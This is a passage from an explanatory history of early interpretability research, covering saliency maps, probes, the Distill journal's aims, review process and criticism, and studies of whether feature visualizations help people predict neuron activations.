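# How interactive journals and open chat communities shaped early interpretability research

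## What was interpretability research like when these venues appeared?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Between 2017 and about 2023, much of their work appeared outside ordinary journals and conferences. Some appeared in Distill, an online journal of interactive articles launched in March 2017, and some on open chat servers or researchers' own websites. The field was young, and researchers had not agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

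### Neurons, weights and activations

A network that detects whether a photograph shows a car receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image). These numbers pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This output is the neuron's activation.

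Suppose three neurons in a middle layer are active for wheels, car windows and fur, and a neuron above them has weights of 2, 1 and −3 on those inputs. The upper neuron is in effect a car detector. A photograph of a car might give activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the upper neuron's activation is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 − 3 × 0 = 2.1. A photograph of a dog might give 0, 0.1 and 0.9, which sum to −2.6 after weighting, so the upper neuron stays at zero.

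The example is unrealistic because its neurons come with labels. In a real network, a training algorithm sets the weights by running labelled photographs through the network, measuring the error, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeating. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained their network for *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training produces millions of weights that work, but no record of what any of them is for. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus complained that without a clear idea of how these networks worked, building better ones came down to trial and error.

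Researchers hoped to find features and circuits among the numbers. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a wheel or a curve at a given angle. A circuit is a group of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation, so the wheel, window, fur and car neurons above form a toy circuit. This vocabulary comes mostly from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a Distill essay about an image classifier named InceptionV1. *Zoom In* describes a real car neuron in that network, which has positive weights for windows at the top of its patch of the image and for wheels at the bottom.

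They also found that the next layer of InceptionV1 has no neuron that responds only to cars. The car feature is instead spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A feature may therefore be a combination of neurons, so naming each neuron is not enough to interpret a network. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

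### Saliency maps

Few people who studied image classifiers in the mid-2010s worked at this level of detail. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two language-model researchers, describes the saliency map as the dominant interpretability method in computer vision at the time. A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that most influenced the network's output.

The version in Simonyan and colleagues shows the reasoning. If the score for "car" were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would measure its importance. A deep network is not a plain weighted sum, but close to any one photograph it behaves roughly like one:

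S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S is the score for the class, I is the image as a list of pixel values, b is a constant, and w is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. The map shows the absolute value of each entry in w at its pixel's position. For colour images, it shows the largest absolute value across the three channels. The calculation needs no extra labels and only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

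The maps did carry information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winning system's error rate was 29.9%, but it had learned from examples of object positions, while theirs had learned only from category labels.

Many variants followed, some of which aimed at cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the same image. Researchers often judged such methods by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this could be badly misleading. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that explains the network should change beyond recognition during this process. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM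 did change, but those from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same throughout. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures much like those from the failing methods. People had been mistaking outlines of the input for explanations of the network's output.

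Even a saliency map that passes these tests has a narrower use than its popularity suggested, because it shows which pixels influence the output but not what the network does with them. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah, a founder of Distill and lead author of *Zoom In*, later confirmed that he had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still recommend saliency methods for debugging and first-pass auditing, but consider them insufficient on their own for explaining a network's internal computation.

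### Probes and attention maps

Researchers on language models sometimes borrowed saliency maps, but much of their work, according to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), tried to establish what linguistic information a network captures, such as whether a noun is plural or which word is the verb.

Their main tool was the probe, also called a diagnostic classifier. A researcher runs sentences through a trained network, records the activations at some layer, and trains a small separate classifier to predict a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from those activations alone. If this classifier succeeds, the researcher infers that the information is present at that layer.

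A probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems that a network has learned grammar. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an experiment by Zhang and Bowman in which probes recovered parts of speech quite accurately from a network with random weights. The activations of a random network still depend on which words are nearby, and the probe can learn the grammar from that by itself. Adebayo and colleagues found much the same problem in vision in the same year as Zhang and Bowman's experiment, when a standard technique gave sensible-looking results on a network that had learned nothing.

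A probe's accuracy alone cannot show that a language model uses the information the probe finds. One way to test this was to change the model's internal states. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read the grammatical number of the subject from those states, then used the probes' errors to nudge the states towards the correct answer. The model's own predictions improved, which suggests that it was using the information.

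Attention maps were the other popular tool. For each word in a sentence, a transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, computes attention weights that control how much each word contributes to the next layer. Researchers drew these weights as grids or lines and compared them with grammar. Mareček and Rosa, for example, built sentence trees from the weights, and the trees often contained noun phrases and short verb phrases but missed larger units.

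Researchers presented much of this work at BlackboxNLP, a workshop attached to a large conference on language processing. The first one was held in Brussels on 1 November 2018, according to its proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018). Alishahi and colleagues, who organized it, counted 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, and gave the best paper award to the study by Giulianelli and colleagues. Many people were therefore interested in the insides of networks, but the language researchers and the circle around Distill largely worked separately.

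### How machine learning researchers published

In machine learning, conferences do most of what journals do in other sciences. Authors submit a PDF of about eight pages by a fixed deadline, a few anonymous reviewers score it, the authors reply, and a committee accepts or rejects the paper a few months later. Many authors also post the paper on arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that anyone can read before or without peer review. Researchers learn about new work through preprints, but their jobs and reputations depend heavily on conference publications.

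A static PDF has little room for research that consists of pictures. Adebayo and colleagues fitted 17 stages for each of several methods into one figure to show how the results for a single bird photograph changed as they randomized a network. They put much of the remaining evidence in an appendix. A reader who wanted to try a different photograph had to get the code.

Evaluation was a harder problem than space. A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and reports its score on a benchmark, a shared test used to compare methods. A study of one neuron has no such score. *Zoom In* gives seven kinds of evidence that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors, including synthetic images that strongly activate the neurons, photographs that do the same, the effect of rotating those photographs, and a version of the detector with every weight set by hand. Together, this evidence is fairly persuasive,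 but it doesn't give reviewers a single number to compare with earlier results.

Olah and colleagues thought that the field had no shared standard for judging interpretability work. Deep learning researchers tended to want a benchmark, and those who studied how people use computers tended to want user studies. The essay proposes to borrow from natural science instead and study the network as a biologist studies an organism. Researchers would make a specific claim about a small part of the network, then try to prove it wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. The drawback is narrow scope, since a true claim about a few neurons doesn't explain the whole model. The essay also mentions a worry within the field that others saw the work as "too qualitative" and unscientific.

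That is one group's impression, not a count of rejected papers, and some of the group's members had by then built their own venue. Qualitative work could get published. Barez and colleagues describe the early neuron studies, including the one by Zeiler and Fergus, as largely manual, and several are now standard references. Language researchers had a similar complaint. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of them had struggled to find an audience before the BlackboxNLP workshop. They responded within the conference system, first with that workshop and from 2020 with a track at their main conference. The plan behind *Zoom In*, a long series of small, picture-heavy findings about a single network, probably fitted the conference system worst.

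### Explorable explanations

The idea for interactive articles came from outside machine learning. The interface designer Bret Victor popularized the term "explorable explanation" for an article whose figures the reader can manipulate to test an idea while reading. *Explorable Explanations* (Victor, 2011) starts from the complaint that a reader of ordinary text can form a question but can't answer it on the page.

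One of the essay's examples is a California ballot proposal to charge car owners $18 a year for the upkeep of state parks. The reader can drag the 18 to another number, and the sentences about the parks' budget and attendance change to match. Another example is a textbook passage on a digital audio filter with adjustable settings. Adjusting them can show the reader that the author's formula for one setting is only an approximation. Victor considered the controls secondary. He wrote that most interactive widgets leave people to work things out alone, whereas an explanation needs an author who guides the reader and raises the questions.

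The form took a while to settle. In a blog post also titled *Explorable Explanations*, Case (2014) reported that the participants in a 20-person workshop on teaching with interactivity had never agreed on a name for what they did. By February 2024, Victor thought the name had spread too far. He wrote in a postscript that it now seemed to cover "any article with interactive pictures". He recommended Distill there, but added that almost all such articles set out to teach. He had meant something more combative, a written argument based on visible models that readers can alter to dispute the conclusion. Interpretability researchers had use for both kinds, to teach newcomers and to let sceptics check a claim about a neuron.

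### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

Most of the dates from 2020 to 2024 follow the slides that Saphra and Wiegreffe prepared for a talk on their paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Distill launches. |
| Later in 2017 | Distill publishes *Feature Visualization*, on making images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. |
| October 2018 | Adebayo and colleagues release their tests of saliency maps. |
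| 1 November 2018 | The first BlackboxNLP workshop meets in Brussels. |
| 10 March 2020 | *Zoom In* appears in Distill's Circuits thread, a growing collection of short articles on one topic. |
| July 2020 | The Association for Computational Linguistics holds its first conference track on interpretability. |
| April 2021 | The Circuits thread in Distill comes to an end. |
| July 2021 | Distill goes on hiatus. |
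| December 2021 | Former Circuits authors, now at the AI company Anthropic, begin the Transformer Circuits Thread on a website of their own and turn from images to language. |
| March 2022 | The same group reports on induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns in text. |
| 2023 | The conference ICLR publishes the first papers that describe themselves as mechanistic interpretability. |
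| 2024 | ICML, another leading conference, hosts its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability. |
| 2026 | Barez and colleagues publish their survey, which traces the foundations of mechanistic interpretability partly to Distill. |

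## How did Distill work as a journal?

Chris Olah and Shan Carter launched Distill on 20 March 2017 while working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. They wanted interactive articles and careful explanations to count as research, and explained why in a launch post, *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017). Machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals, but none specialized in this kind of work, and those that published PDFs couldn't include interactive diagrams. Many good contributions therefore didn't count as "real academic contributions", and the people who made them missed out on the support that academics get for publishing.

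Researchers could already publish interactive articles on blogs, but blog posts counted for little on a CV. On Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the editors described a common workaround they called the proxy paper, a conventional paper that a researcher wrote about an unusual demonstration or tool mainly to get credit for it. The editors thought this wasted effort, and that researchers wouldn't need proxy papers if a peer-reviewed journal accepted the demonstrations themselves.

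### Research debt

Two days after the launch, Olah and Carter (2017) published a longer argument in Distill, titled *Research Debt*. They compare learning a field to climbing a mountain that every generation of researchers makes taller. They think much of the climb is avoidable, though most people accept it as a rite of passage. They liken the avoidable part to the debt programmers build up when they write quick, messy code and leave the tidying for later. They define research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Interpretive labour is the work of conveying an idea from one person to another, and the person explaining can do most of it or leave most of it to the audience.

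The balance matters more as a field grows. Suppose N researchers all try to follow each other's work. Each explains one idea, at a cost of a hours, and has to understand everyone else's, at a cost of b hours per idea. The cost per person is then roughly

a + bN

In an invented example, an explanation takes 20 hours to write and 5 hours to understand, and each member of a group writes one and reads everyone else's. Each member spends about 70 hours in a group of 10 and about 520 in a group of 100. If everyone spends 40 hours writing instead, and this cuts the reading time to 2 hours, the totals fall to about 60 and 240. The extra writing saves little time in the small group but more than half in the large one. Olah and Carter's own example is Olah's blog, where an average post had over 100,000 readers. Saving each reader one second saves a total of nearly 28 hours.

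Olah and Carter argue that when keeping up takes too much effort, researchers protect themselves by specializing, and the field splits into groups that have trouble building on each other's work. Their model is only a sketch, since nobody in a large field reads everybody else, and they did not measure how much reading time an extra hour of writing saves.

They also reject the view that explaining only polishes finished research. A better notation or picture often changes the idea, they write, and finding one can take as much understanding as the original discovery. The editors later gave an example in their August 2018 editorial, *Distill Update 2018*. Gabriel Goh had written an early Distill article on momentum, a training technique in which each adjustment of the weights carries over part of the previous one. While turning a mental picture of the mathematics into an interactive diagram,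 Goh found gaps in that picture and noticed an unexpected effect of momentum. The example illustrates the claim, though it is a single case that the journal's own editors chose.

If explaining is this hard, one textbook author can't clear a whole field's research debt, and neither can hired writers who don't do research. Olah and Carter wanted a recognized specialist, the "research distiller", to work alongside theoreticians and experimentalists. They believed that almost nobody filled this role, although they thought many people would like to. Aspiring distillers had no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, and the underlying problem was that other researchers did not see the work as a real contribution. Some researchers do gain from making their work look difficult, but in Olah and Carter's experience this didn't motivate most good ones. The case for a journal depended on this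 diagnosis, which came from the founders' impressions of their colleagues rather than from a survey.

### Editors and backers

Olah and Carter were the founding editors. A steering committee of better-known people supported them, including Michael Nielsen of YC Research, a lab set up by the startup investor Y Combinator. Nielsen (2017), OpenAI and DeepMind all announced the journal on the same day. For OpenAI, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) wrote that Karpathy would join the committee and Brockman would help fund a prize. DeepMind also sponsored the prize, and Shakir Mohamed, who wrote its announcement with Helen King (Mohamed and King, 2017), joined the committee. The publisher Packt listed Mike Bostock, who created the web graphics library d3.js, as another member.

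In their posts, Distill's backers offered their names and prize money. The editors were volunteers who ran the journal on top of their research jobs, and authors appeared to pay no fees. David Rosenthal, who blogs about digital preservation, could find no statement of who paid for the journal itself. In *Distill: Is This What Journals Should Look Like?* (2017), he presumed that Google and Y Combinator covered some of the cost and warned that this could raise questions about editorial independence.

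In other respects Olah and Carter copied the formalities of an ordinary journal. Distill had a serial number for library catalogues, each article had a permanent identifier (a DOI), and Google Scholar listed the articles, so other researchers could cite them in the usual way. Authors could submit new results, explanations of old ones, commentary, or artefacts such as datasets, at any length. On the submission page, the editors suggested judging whether an article was suitable by whether its authors would spend as long on it as it needed, and warned that this was often more than 100 hours.

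They also refused articles that were substantially the same as something formally published elsewhere, because they did not want people to see Distill as a place for blog posts that accompany preprints. The rule makes sense given the founders' theory, since a journal can hardly confer credit on work that has already earned it elsewhere. But it also made publishing in Distill risky for young researchers, who had to give up publishing the same work at a conference that employers already recognized.

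### From draft to published article

Distill ran on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and track changes to it. Authors began by copying an example article, which Distill's GitHub account still offers with the instruction to "clone, rename, start writing!" They then wrote their own article as a web page in the copied repository, a project folder that keeps the history of its edits. They could keep the repository private as long as they gave Distill's reviewers access, and they submitted the article by emailing the editors.

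Software rebuilt each draft automatically, a practice programmers call continuous integration, and put it at a password-protected web address. Authors could send one link to friends and colleagues, who would always see the latest version.

An editor then took about one to four weeks to decide whether the submission suited the journal. If it did, the editor recruited outside reviewers, and peer review took roughly another one to three months. The reviewers wrote their comments as GitHub issues, the discussion threads programmers normally use to report bugs, and authors could reply there and revise the article.

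After the editors revised their procedures in 2018, reviewers also filled in a worksheet with eleven scores from 1 to 5. One score is for the significance of the work, and five are for communication, such as structure, readability and the value of the diagrams. The other five are for scientific integrity, including how well the evidence supports the claims, how easily someone could replicate or refute the results, and whether the authors examine the article's limitations critically. These criteria suited studies of single neurons because a better explanation or a new interface counts as a contribution, as a new result does, and no score depends on a benchmark.

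When Distill published an article, it made the repository public, including the reviews. A reader of Goh's article could read the early drafts and follow the argument between author and reviewers. For unpublished articles, the authors decided whether to release the reviews. The public record therefore shows much more about how reviewers treated published articles than unpublished ones.

Review continued after publication. Readers could open issues or submit pull requests, which are edits the author can accept or decline. Some of Goh's readers corrected typos, others made more thorough edits, and a few started discussions with the author. If an author ignored a serious objection, Distill could display it in the article's margin. It is less clear how well this worked in the long run. Distill's GitHub account still shows 20 open issues for an introduction to graph neural networks and 19 for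 an article on Gaussian processes. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, calls the process clunky and thinks it hindered precise feedback, but doubts that a smoother process alone would have gotten readers to comment. On alphaXiv, a site built for commenting on preprints, most papers have no comments.

Rosenthal wanted to know whether such articles would last. He loaded one from Distill, switched off his laptop's Wi-Fi and found that the interactive examples still worked, because the browser had already downloaded all the code. An archive could therefore keep a working copy, in principle as easily as it keeps a PDF. He was less confident about preserving the discussions on GitHub, which is not an archive, or any future article that needed more computing power than a browser has.

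### The first year in numbers

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers. Its editors reported over a million unique readers, 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations per paper. They wrote that this average would place Distill in the top 2% of the journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers that attract attention. An average of 23 over 12 papers is also only about 276 citations in total, so one or two popular articles could account for much of it. The comparison also relied on counts from Google Scholar, which includes preprints and theses that the index mostly leaves out.

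The readership figures are harder to dismiss, although page views don't show whether anyone understood the articles. Several articles also linked to notebooks, web pages where readers can rerun and change the code behind a figure without installing anything. Notebook use is a better sign of engagement. More than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who viewed those articles. That is a small share, but 6,000 is a lot of people, by academic standards, to try out the code behind a handful of papers.

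The Distill Prize was going less well. It was meant to give awards of $10,000 each for clear explanations of machine learning, wherever they appeared. According to the prize's rules, Olah, Greg Brockman, the Google engineer Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project had put up $125,000. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, gave $25,000 and handled the administration. It wrote on its grant page, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, that it hoped to encourage a culture of understanding how machine learning systems work and to meet researchers who write clearly about them. It thought the prize might also make machine learning more interpretable, but this was not a major reason for the grant.

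The editors had planned to make their first decisions about the prize by the end of February 2018, but by August they had 59 submissions and had not chosen a winner. Several entries were lecture series with many hours of material, which the editors had not expected and had no good way to judge. They partly blamed the delay on their own perfectionism and set a new target of Thanksgiving.

### The 2018 change of review policy

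Perfectionism had also slowed down the journal. Few researchers could both do the science and design the graphics, so in the first year the volunteer editors taught them. This took as much as 20 to 80 hours per article and left the editors badly overloaded.

An editor who had spent weeks helping to shape an article also had to decide whether it was good enough to publish. The editors described these dual roles as "paralyzing" and admitted that some authors had received slow, indecisive reviews.

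Under the new policy, Distill no longer promised to mentor authors. Authors had to submit a complete article, and the editors judged it as it stood. The worksheet showed authors in advance what the reviewers would look for. The editors also planned to help authors in ways that took less of their own time, to recruit more editors, and to publish more short articles on narrow topics. They worried that their high standards led researchers to hold back early results until they were polished, which might be bad for the field, but they left that problem for later.

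The change relieved the editors but worked against the journal's original purpose. Olah and Carter had argued that aspiring distillers had nowhere to learn, and Distill had taught its first authors. Some teaching continued. In January 2020, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), a blog post about writing the Distill article of the same title, described editors who spent a lot of time passing on their skills and ways of thinking. The article may have come under the old policy, though, which still covered articles already in progress. The work involved rereading a textbook, long sessions at a whiteboard and, a couple of times, deleting the whole draft and starting again. The author estimated that both the writing and the review take about twice as long as for a conference paper, but still recommended the experience.

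### Early criticism

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, wrote the harshest early assessment in June 2018, two months before the editorial. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), he called it tempting to write Distill off as a "corporate vanity journal". By his count, 21 of its 26 authors were from Google and 12 had been editors of the journal. Google owned the web address. Olah and Carter had described Distill as an independent organization, but Anderson found no sign that it was a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and a member of the advisory board and got no reply.

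Distill had only three editors: Olah, Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan, a visualization researcher who joined in May 2018, two months after his own paper appeared there. Anderson counted 12 by adding up the six, five and one articles that they had co-written, so his 26 "authors" are names on articles, with some people counted several times. Excluding the editors leaves 14 names, 9 of them from Google, which lowers Google's share from 81% to 64%. That is still high for a journal that claimed independence. The editors' share, nearly half of all the names, is if anything the more serious finding.

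Other parts of the criticism are weaker. Anderson doubted that the prize could be fair when so many of the journal's authors were also its editors, but the prize was legally separate and open to work published anywhere. He suggested that Google kept its distance from Distill to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities, but offered only circumstantial evidence. He also thought the journal was losing momentum, as it had published one paper so far that year.

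Google's share may have been large simply because an article that takes over 100 hours is easier to write when an employer supports the work. Oderinwale similarly argues that academics are often too busy for anything that doesn't advance their careers, and expects platforms like Distill to attract mainly people from outside universities. If that is right, the founders' plan had a weakness from the start, because the journal offered academic credit, but many of the people who had time to write for it worked in industry and needed that credit less.

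In the August editorial, Distill's editors wrote that conflicts of interest came up often because their community was small. Few people combined machine learning with this style of communication, and many of them knew each other. When an editor had written a paper or couldn't be objective about it, an independent researcher took over as acting editor. At first the editors found acting editors through the steering committee, with much help from the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow. They had to do this so often that the new policy let them choose an acting editor themselves. The acting editor had to be at arm's length from the authors, and Distill published the acting editor's name with the article. The editors also hoped to reduce these conflicts by adding colleagues and slowly expanding into other disciplines.

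These rules dealt with the fairness of individual decisions, and publishing the reviews let outsiders check some of those decisions. The rules did not address Anderson's complaint about the institution. He thought Distill should separate from the company that employed its editors. All three still worked there in the summer of 2018.

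## What did interactive figures show, and could readers trust them?

Many of Distill's interpretability articles relied on pictures of what neurons respond to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explained how to make these pictures, and two later articles, from 2018 and 2019, built them into figures that readers could hover over, click and zoom. The pictures are attractive and often look meaningful. Saliency maps had also looked meaningful, and from 2020 researchers tested how much people could learn from Distill's images.

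### How feature visualization works

A saliency map starts from a photograph. Feature visualization starts from a neuron and produces a new image that strongly activates it.

The researcher begins with random noise, runs it through the trained network and records the chosen neuron's activation. One backward pass gives the gradient of this activation with respect to the image, and the researcher adds a small multiple of that gradient to the image. This brightens pixels that raise the activation and darkens those that lower it, so the new image activates the neuron a little more strongly. The researcher repeats this step many times, a process called gradient ascent. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

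In symbols, the procedure searches for the image

x* = arg max over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is one form of regularization, a general name for any method that keeps the result close to natural images.

InceptionV1 applies each set of weights at every position in the image, so a wheel detector produces a grid of activations, known as a channel. Most images in the article maximize an entire channel, and researchers often call the channel a neuron for short. The method also works for an output class, where the authors preferred to maximize the raw score rather than the probability, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

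Without regularization, the activation rises but the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns that photographs don't contain. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network. The authors didn't fully understand where the patterns come from, but part of the cause seems to be that layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring activations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

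Researchers had tried many remedies, which the article sorts into three families. One of these, frequency penalization, acts on the noise directly. R(x) can add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the researcher can blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods also weaken real edges, because those are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels too.

Transformation robustness means moving the image slightly before each step. Distill's recipe shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in the right place fails after a small shift, so the procedure produces patterns that tolerate small changes.

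The third family uses a learned prior, usually a second network trained on photographs, to restrict the search to realistic images. It gives the most photorealistic results. But if the picture contains a dog's ear, it is hard to tell whether the ear came from the network under study or the second network.

The authors combined transformation robustness with preconditioning, which changes the optimization steps but not the objective. They described the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, rescaled the waves to have equal energy, and removed the usual correlations between colours. The images looked much better and developed faster. The authors couldn't say whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads to a different kind of image.

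A single image can also mislead because it is incomplete. An image optimized for one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then made several images at once, with an added term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

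Instead of optimizing an image, a researcher could search the dataset for photographs that strongly activate the neuron. Photographs show more variety, but they also contain whatever usually appears with the feature. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so a neuron that detects eyes and one that detects faces may respond most strongly to nearly the same photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it. This was the main argument for synthetic images, and later experiments tested it.

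### What readers could do with the figures

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined feature visualization with other methods to get closer to explaining why a network classified a particular photograph as it did, which an image of one neuron can't do. They started with the semantic dictionary, which lists the most active neurons at one position in a photograph and shows each one's feature visualization instead of its index number. For a photograph of a Labrador, the list might contain images that look like a floppy ear, a snout and fur. They preferred images to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are.

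They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the score S of a class:

contribution ≈ a × ∂S/∂a

A neuron's estimated effect on the score is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. Saliency maps use the same kind of linear approximation, but here it is applied inside the network. A user can therefore ask whether the floppy ear mattered for "Labrador retriever", which makes more sense than asking about the colour of one pixel.

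In the article's figures, readers could hover over part of the photograph to see which classes it supported and which positions in other layers were connected to it. Clicking on a neuron showed which neurons in lower layers had contributed most to it and which neurons in higher layers it supported. For each layer shown, the authors had computed how much every position contributed to each of the 1,000 classes. A PDF has room for only a few of these views, which the author has to choose. In the interactive version, a sceptical reader could check the others.

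Hundreds of neurons are too many to inspect, even with good pictures. The authors combined neurons that were active together into a small number of groups, using matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. The groups were easier to read, but each set of groups applied to only one photograph and lost some of the information.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million training photographs, rather than just one, through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange these activations on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together. They then drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average. They also labelled each cell with the class it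 most supported.

In a middle layer, the top left of the atlas shows animal heads, followed further down by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and finally water. Readers could zoom in, switch between layers, or fade out everything that didn't support a chosen class. For "fireboat", mostly windows, cranes and water remained in one layer.

The authors also used the atlas to make predictions they could test. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side seemed to mix a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". In another comparison, the network seemed to use its steam locomotive detectors to recognize scuba divers' air tanks.

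The team then tested ten such patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two photographs out of five, or one in two when the team chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come from covering part of the animal. This is the best evidence in the three articles that the pictures can reveal something true, because the prediction could have failed on the photographs. But the evidence comes from selected cases, since the team tested only one network and noted that many comparisons reveal no such patch. Adding noodles to a frying pan, to make the network answer "wok", had a weaker effect.

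Readers have to interpret the layout of an atlas more cautiously than its individual images. UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so its settings affect which regions are adjacent, and a smooth path across the map may not correspond to a smooth change inside the network. Averaging can hide features if the cells are too large. Carter and colleagues also found that the atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare, so they are of little use to someone trying to improve a model.

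### Notebooks and visual habits

In a Google blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released Lucid, a code library for making feature visualizations, and notebooks that reproduced the article's figures. Distill's editors described a gradual path from reading to interactive diagrams, then to notebooks and new experiments. They wrote that interesting experiments could sometimes take only minutes.

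The editors counted more than 6,000 notebook readers, but that count doesn't show how many ran their own experiments or whether they learned anything. Those readers chose to open the code, so they were probably more interested than other readers. To test whether interactivity helps, researchers would need to give one group an interactive article and a similar group a static version, then ask both groups the same questions.

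Distill's visual habits are easier to trace. Its articles showed neurons as grids of images, put dataset photographs next to synthetic images, linked diagrams so that hovering over one changed another, and attached runnable notebooks. Not all of this was new, since some earlier papers had also shown several synthetic images per neuron. But the conventions spread widely. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online interpretability textbook, reprints Distill's picture of noise turning into a finished visualization. Barez and colleagues published notebooks with their 2026 survey so that readers could reproduce key findings.

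### Whether the images help people predict activations

If an image explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what else will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in a laboratory for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the same neuron. The reference images were either synthetic images made with Distill's method or photographs from the dataset. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

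In the first experiment, with 10 people, participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, so the images carried useful information. With photographs, which the team had meant as a simple baseline, participants were right 92% of the time, more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

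The experiments also addressed narrower questions about Distill's style, including the worry that authors had published only the prettiest neurons. Participants did about as well with randomly chosen neurons as with ones that Olah and his co-authors had picked as easy to interpret. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Showing nine images instead of one tended to help, which supports the use of grids. Opinions of the synthetic images varied greatly, and a few participants found them exhausting to interpret.

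One objection is that reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the test items are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how networks respond to natural images. That is a fair answer for practical use, but it doesn't settle whether photographs show what causes a neuron to respond. Suppose a neuron detects dogs' eyes, but a participant concludes from the photographs that it detects dogs' faces. The participant will still choose the right answer, because the correct photograph contains both.

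After reviewers and audiences raised questions of this kind, the team designed a harder task, which Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. The square lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more strongly. Synthetic images should be especially helpful in this task if they isolate the cause of an activation.

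The team recruited online workers and tested 50 of them with each of five kinds of reference images. The table shows the average accuracy in both studies.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
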